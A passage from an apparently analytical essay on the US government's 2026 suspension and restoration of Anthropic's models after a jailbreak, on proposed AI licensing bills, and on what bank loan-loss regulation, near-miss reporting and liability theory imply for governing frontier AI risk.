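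Anthropic has not put a figure on its losses. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that similar government actions could happen again and could seriously damage its reputation whatever the outcome.

### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls. This sequence makes sense if the government cared most about who could use the model, since it could name the users of Mythos 5 but anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

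Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If they did, concern about the old safeguards was a weak reason for keeping the model offline.

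The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued existing work. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited Anthropic's cooperation on "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to change the license requirements again. Another developer could not tell from these letters whether the classifier, the promises or both had satisfied Lutnick.

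### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government asked it not to. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news". On 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

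President Trump had already ordered a gentler procedure on 2 June. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those partners.

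Under the order's capability threshold, a model is covered if it scores high enough on a classified test of its cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". Lutnick wrote to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, when the deadline for setting the threshold was still seven weeks away.

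The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary framework can miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if its definition is too narrow, or if the review is too short.

### Is this licensing?

The executive order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licensing or approval requirement for new AI models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created one anyway. He says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, no developer can treat a government request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political right.

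Kessler's testimony supports them. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's path. He also said the June letter did not need the review by other departments that a normal license application receives. He expected more rules on model releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

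In one respect, developers have less protection than they would under a licensing system, where applicants can normally read the requirements and appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that the framework was still secret, leaving even the models it covered unclear.

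Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries that nobody can check whether it was legitimate. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. These events don't show that the June order was retaliation, but published evidence would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

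### Bills that would set the rules in advance

Members of Congress have proposed laws that would give the government a clearer power to act before harm occurs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes two that go further than the AI Kill Switch Act, which allows intervention only after an incident. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

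Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Without approval, a model would stay off the market even if the government had no evidence that it was dangerous. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could sell Fable 5 until an official objected.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see evidence from training and internal tests, where the Hugging Face break-in began. The regulator could also require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months. That is a long time, given that Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5 in just over a year.

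| Measure | What permits action | Who decides | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | An unpublished evaluation of risk | Secretary of Commerce | The company or its customers, in court on narrow grounds |
| Voluntary framework | A classified test of cyber ability | Director of the National Security Agency | Nobody under the order itself, which creates no enforceable rights |
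| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A plan to release an advanced model | New regulator | The developer, under ordinary court review unless Congress excludes it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluations, including by officials inside the company | New regulator | The developer, on the same basis |

Congress could also leave the export power in place and add protections. Conner suggests letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that the executive branch discloses the restriction, courts can review it and Congress can override it. Mayer Brown mentions that the Commerce Department could take a smaller step without a new law, by publishing an export control that applies to every developer and gives a technical description of the models that concern the department.

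### Speed against predictability

Officials who suspect that a model could help a foreign army break into computer systems may not have weeks to write a rule. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the case for the suspension order as stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. A needless suspension costs money and weakens security somewhat, but the government can lift it, whereas it cannot take back an attack plan the model has already given to a spy.

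Flexible powers also cover dangers that the drafters did not foresee, and they are harder to game. A published threshold lets developers stay just below it, much as German banks rated companies just above the accounting cutoff. Keeping the test classified prevents a company from training its model to score well or badly on it.

Developers cannot prepare for a standard they have never seen. Anthropic argued that a government recall of every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no company knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based," according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and therefore never hired the experts needed to assess them.

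A regulator could publish some criteria without revealing the test. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. According to Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A regulator should be wary of a scale written by the companies it would apply to, but with even a flawed scale, officials in June would have had to say what made this jailbreak serious.

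Classified evidence makes it hard to publish reasons, but someone else can still check them. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), with twelve questions about the evidence and the conditions for lifting the order. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

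## How far the evidence from banks applies to AI

Evidence about bank rules is useful for AI only where the two share the features that made those rules work or fail. One difference is that moving a loan to stage 2 only changes a bank's accounts, while Lutnick's order took two AI models away from their users for nearly three weeks.

### Nine cases compared

| Case | What someone observes | Who makes the estimate | Jump at the threshold | Cost of a false alarm | Did the rule hold when costly? |
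|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incurred-loss rule, 2007–09 | A loss event | Bank, with auditors | Large in a crisis | Low | Many banks delayed |
| IFRS 9 stages | A rise in default risk | Bank, with auditors | Provision rises roughly four- to eightfold | Lower profit, less credit | Some banks chose favorable ratings |
| Expected-loss rules in 2020 | Economic forecasts | Bank | Steep under IFRS 9, none under CECL | Less credit in a recession | Authorities softened it within weeks |
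| Spain's formula | Loan growth and past losses | Bank of Spain | None | Slightly less credit | Regulator loosened it in 2005 |
| AI incident laws | Mostly actual harm | Developer | Usually just a report | An unneeded report | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's policy | Tests and forecasts | Anthropic | Once a pause, now mostly plans | Delay, blocked users | Board rewrote it |
| OpenAI's framework | Tests | OpenAI | A halt on paper | Weeks of delay | Partly |
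| Limits on estimated risk | Expert estimates | Developer or outside experts | Potentially all or nothing | Delay | Untested |
| June 2026 export order | An unpublished evaluation | Commerce Department | Full withdrawal | Weeks without the models | Lifted after 18 days |

Most of the rules that became expensive were weakened, regardless of who had the power to weaken them. This lesson applies to AI more easily than the others because it depends on incentives, not on anything specific to loans. Nine cases are too few to show how often expensive rules are weakened, and the AI incident laws have not yet cost anyone much.

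A firm gains more from a favorable judgment when crossing a threshold brings a larger jump in consequences. For AI, the jump can be very large, from an ordinary release to a halt in development. Preparation makes it smaller. In 2025, Anthropic acted on an inconclusive test when its safeguards were ready and acting required neither a pause nor a long delay.

Lawmakers can also provide for smaller steps than a shutdown. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to be able to throttle their systems as well as suspend them or shut them down. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier objects that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified.

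False alarms are mostly reversible in both fields. A bank that sets aside money for a loss that never comes can later add it back to its profit, although it cannot recover the lending it gave up. A developer can still release a delayed model, but its customers go without it in the meantime and a rival may win some of them.

### Many loans, few models

A bank with 100,000 loans can check its default forecasts every year. A forecast of 1% means 1,000 expected defaults, and if borrowers default independently, chance will rarely move the total by more than about 60. A total of 1,500 would show that the forecast was wrong or that the economy had changed.

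An AI developer releases only a few major models a year. Suppose it releases five and estimates that each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the estimate is right, the chance of no disaster is 95%. If the true chance is 5% per model, the chance of no disaster is still 77%, so the developer would probably not discover its mistake.

The data may also become less useful. Jackson and colleagues point out that as attackers come to use AI routinely, it will be harder to find out how well they would do without it. Analysts need that baseline to estimate how much danger a new model adds.

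Some AI harms occur in large numbers. A classifier that checks millions of conversations fails often enough for a developer to measure its error rate, and a company can count cases of fraud. Methods from banking suit these harms better than they suit a biological attack.

The failures of bank forecasting tell us more about AI than its successes do, because AI developers have so little data. Banks with decades of default records still overreacted to current conditions, so developers without such records are unlikely to forecast rare disasters better. Evidence that banks recognized losses earlier under IFRS 9 is weaker support for AI forecasts, because those banks had default records to work from.

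### Absorbing losses and preventing them

A provision only ensures that the bank has set money aside if a borrower defaults, and does not make the borrower more likely to repay. Developers use safeguards to prevent harm, so the closest equivalent in banking is the decision not to lend.

A bank that makes half the necessary provision for a loss still covers half of it, but an AI developer that puts half the necessary safeguards in place may achieve almost nothing, because attackers can look for the part it left open.

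Provisions also cover only average losses, while capital covers the rare large ones. The Basel Committee designed its capital formula so that losses should exceed provisions and capital combined in only one year in a thousand. The formula has three main inputs: the probability of default, the share lost on default, and how closely borrowers' fortunes move together.

For the example bank's loans to companies, with a 1% default probability, the formula implies that about 14% of borrowers default in that one-in-a-thousand year. The bank then loses 5.6 million euros. Provisions for an average year cover 0.4 million, so capital has to cover the other 5.2 million, 13 times as much. (The full formula requires more capital for longer loans.)

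Catastrophic AI risk resembles a bank's extreme losses (the 5.2 million) more than its average losses (the 0.4 million). The research on IFRS 9 and CECL mostly concerns how banks estimate average losses, which is easier than estimating extreme ones. For extreme losses, regulators set the formula and the one-in-a-thousand standard instead of asking each bank for its own forecast, and they let banks with approved models supply some of the inputs.

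Even that formula would not work for AI. It assumes a large number of small loans, so that bad luck with individual borrowers averages out and only the risks they share remain. With a few AI models that each have many millions of users, one flaw can affect all of a model's users at once. No developer's capital could cover the losses from a pandemic either, so safety has to rely mainly on prevention.

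### Is competition the AI version of procyclicality?

In both procyclicality and competition between AI developers, firms protect themselves in ways that hurt everyone. A bank that cuts lending in a recession preserves its own capital, but if all banks do this, the recession gets worse. A developer that shortens its tests to keep up with a rival gives the rival a reason to do the same.

Expected-loss rules become more demanding as a recession begins, and banks cause damage by following them. With AI, however, the damage comes from developers that relax their rules under competitive pressure, which can increase as their models become more powerful. A credit boom is a closer comparison, because a bank with pessimistic forecasts then loses borrowers to less careful banks.

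Recessions also end, so regulators can let banks draw on a capital buffer in a bad year and expect them to rebuild it in good ones. AI development has no known cycle like this, and a developer that drops a safeguard because of a rival may never have a convenient time to restore it. Banking evidence on temporary relief therefore gives little support to the clauses about rivals in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The evidence on common minimum standards applies better to AI, since banks can also be undercut by less careful competitors.

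### When early action pays

A simple calculation shows what a forecast has to establish. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, L the harm it would cause, and C the cost of acting now. People who wait may still be able to prevent part of the harm once the danger becomes obvious, so let a be the share that only early action averts. On average, acting early averts p × a × L of harm, so it is worthwhile if:

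p × a × L > C

Suppose delaying a model costs $200 million and the possible harm is $10 billion, 80% of which only early action can avert. The break-even probability, C / (a × L), is then $200 million divided by $8 billion, or 2.5%.

If analysts estimate the probability at 2%, the developer should apparently release the model. But if their estimate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%.

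| Probability that the danger is real | Average harm averted | Gain or loss after the $200 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $32 million | −$168 million |
| 2% | $160 million | −$40 million |
| 10% | $800 million | +$600 million |

The right decision depends on what the 2% represents. If it is the average of all the probabilities the analysts consider possible, the drawbacks of delay slightly outweigh its benefits. If it is only the middle of their range, the average may be higher. For example, if they think all three probabilities in the table are equally likely, the average is 4.1%, and the developer should delay. A trigger that uses a single number needs to specify whether that number is the average or the middle of the range.

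The other terms matter just as much. If people could wait for the first incident and still prevent 90% of the harm, a would be 0.1 and the break-even probability would rise to 20%. So waiting makes more sense for common fraud than for a biological weapon.

A cheaper action has a lower break-even probability. If an extra round of outside tests cost $2 million and averted the same harm, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.025%, far below the lowest estimate in the table. Tests alone would avert less harm, but if they averted a tenth as much, the break-even probability would rise only to 0.25%. The same uncertain forecast can therefore justify more testing without justifying a long delay.

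The calculation treats a small chance of an enormous loss the same as a certain loss equal to the expected loss. People who want extra protection against catastrophe would act at lower probabilities than the calculation implies.

### What quiet years reveal

Waiting for an incident is reasonable only if incidents give a useful warning. Suppose a certain kind of AI disaster occurs at random, once every 20 years on average. The chance of five years without one is e^(−5/20), or 78%, even though the danger is real.

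Suppose an analyst thinks the true rate is equally likely to be one disaster every 20 years or one every 200. After five years without a disaster, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. At the higher rate, the chance of seeing no disaster would take about 60 years to fall to 5%.

Organizations can come to accept a warning sign because nothing terrible has followed it so far, which is called "normalization of deviance". Before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded, for example, NASA had found damage to the seals on its booster rockets on earlier flights and kept flying. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies to the organizations behind the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It argues that an organization can follow all its safety procedures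 and still cause a catastrophe. Three disasters chosen in hindsight cannot show how often accepting warning signs ends badly, but they do show why a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

### Near misses as a backstop to forecasts

Near misses can provide evidence much sooner. If they are 20 times as common as disasters, a rate of one disaster every 20 years implies one near miss a year. The chance of five years without a near miss is then e^(−5), or 0.7%. After five such years, the analyst who was undecided between the two rates would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 1%.

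This works only if people notice near misses and report them. If they report just one in ten, the chance of five years without a report rises to 61%. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no widely adopted near-miss surveillance for AI, although mature high-risk industries have it. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that relied only on automated alarms would probably overlook many near misses.

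The factor of 20 is also invented for this example, and the real ratio may change with each new model. Five uneventful years with older models are weak evidence that a much more capable model is safe. Some disasters may come without warning.

American nuclear regulators already look for "precursors", events that raised the chance of damage to a reactor's core without causing it. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts examined 24 of these more closely and classified nine as precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth. Faulty equipment counts as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million.

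The regulators found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, enough to check whether they were becoming more common, and they were not. Two of the 74, both of which began with a loss of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would have given each of those two the same weight as any other precursor.

To weigh near misses this way, the regulators need a model of how a power failure could lead to core damage. Risk models are therefore still necessary, but near misses make them easier to check. Suppose a developer's risk model implies one near miss every ten years. If the model is right, the chance of two or more within a year is about 0.5%. If two do occur, a regulator has good reason to require a new assessment, without having to show which assumption was wrong. This is similar to the 30-day backstop in IFRS 9, which applies whatever the bank has forecast.

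Reports can also reveal dangers that no risk model included, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presents reporting as a complement to other assessments, not a substitute.

People can still draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. If a policy states in advance what an AI developer must do after a near miss, the response depends less on how the developer's managers interpret the event.

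Developers also need to feel safe enough to report. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses.

### Regulation before harm and liability after it

The break-even calculation includes everyone's losses, but a developer deciding whether to delay a model may consider mainly its own. A bank's owners are the first to lose money when it misjudges a loan, whereas if an AI model helps someone carry out an attack, most of the victims may have no connection to the developer.

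Courts can correct this by making the developer pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

- whether firms or public authorities know more about the risk
- whether firms could pay for all the harm they cause
- whether victims would sue
- how much each system costs to run

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) sets out the mathematics. A firm that faces only liability compares the cost of precautions with the damages it expects to pay. It ignores the part of any harm that exceeds its assets, because it could not pay for that part, and discounts the rest by the chance that nobody will sue. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly over many people or is hard to trace.

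Suppose the developer in the earlier example has $2 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued after a disaster that costs society $10 billion. It would expect to pay $1 billion, so its own break-even probability is 25% instead of 2.5%. It would therefore release the model even if it estimated a 10% chance of disaster.

Insurance may help with smaller harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI harm seen so far, but says that catastrophic risks are different.

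Regulation avoids the problem of limited assets, but the regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell which firms are riskier, so it has to set one standard for all of them. If the average possible harm is $10 billion, the regulator would require every developer to act once the probability of harm reaches 2.5%. But a developer whose model could cause only $2 billion of harm should wait until the probability reaches 12.5%, and one whose model could cause $18 billion should act at about 1.4%.

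Shavell finds that using both regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads riskier firms to do more than the minimum. But if firms could pay for very little of the harm, or victims would rarely sue, liability adds nothing to regulation.

Moderate AI harms fit the combined approach, since developers know their products well and can pay for the damage. The worst harms are closer to the case where regulation works alone. Regulators may also know things developers do not, such as which groups are planning attacks. In an extension of the model, a regulator with such information can correct for firms that underestimate the risk.

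### Coarse rules that someone can enforce

Shavell assumes in his model that firms meet the regulator's standard. In practice, someone has to check whether they do, and checking a risk estimate is expensive. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* that this cost can make a crude rule better than a precise one.

A government that wants less alcohol sold on Sundays could tax Sunday sales or ban them. A tax would let the most eager customers pay more and keep buying, but shops could record Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to examine their accounts to catch them. With a ban, the inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any neighbor can report a violation. The ban stops some harmless sales, but it may still do more good than a tax that nobody enforces.

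Bischof and colleagues apply this argument to bank accounting, where Spain's reserve formula was a coarse rule of this kind.

For AI, a coarse rule might bar a developer from releasing a model above a certain size until an outside evaluator has tested it for 30 days. Employees, customers and rivals could tell whether the developer had released the model without the tests, but not whether its estimate of a one-in-ten-thousand risk was honest. The rule would delay some harmless models, and a regulator would still need to check the quality of the tests.

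Coarse rules also encourage workarounds. When Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed anyway through complicated contracts with foreign firms. An AI developer could split a model into several smaller ones, or find ways to get the same ability from less computing power. The regulator would then have to update the size limit regularly, and developers could lobby over each update.
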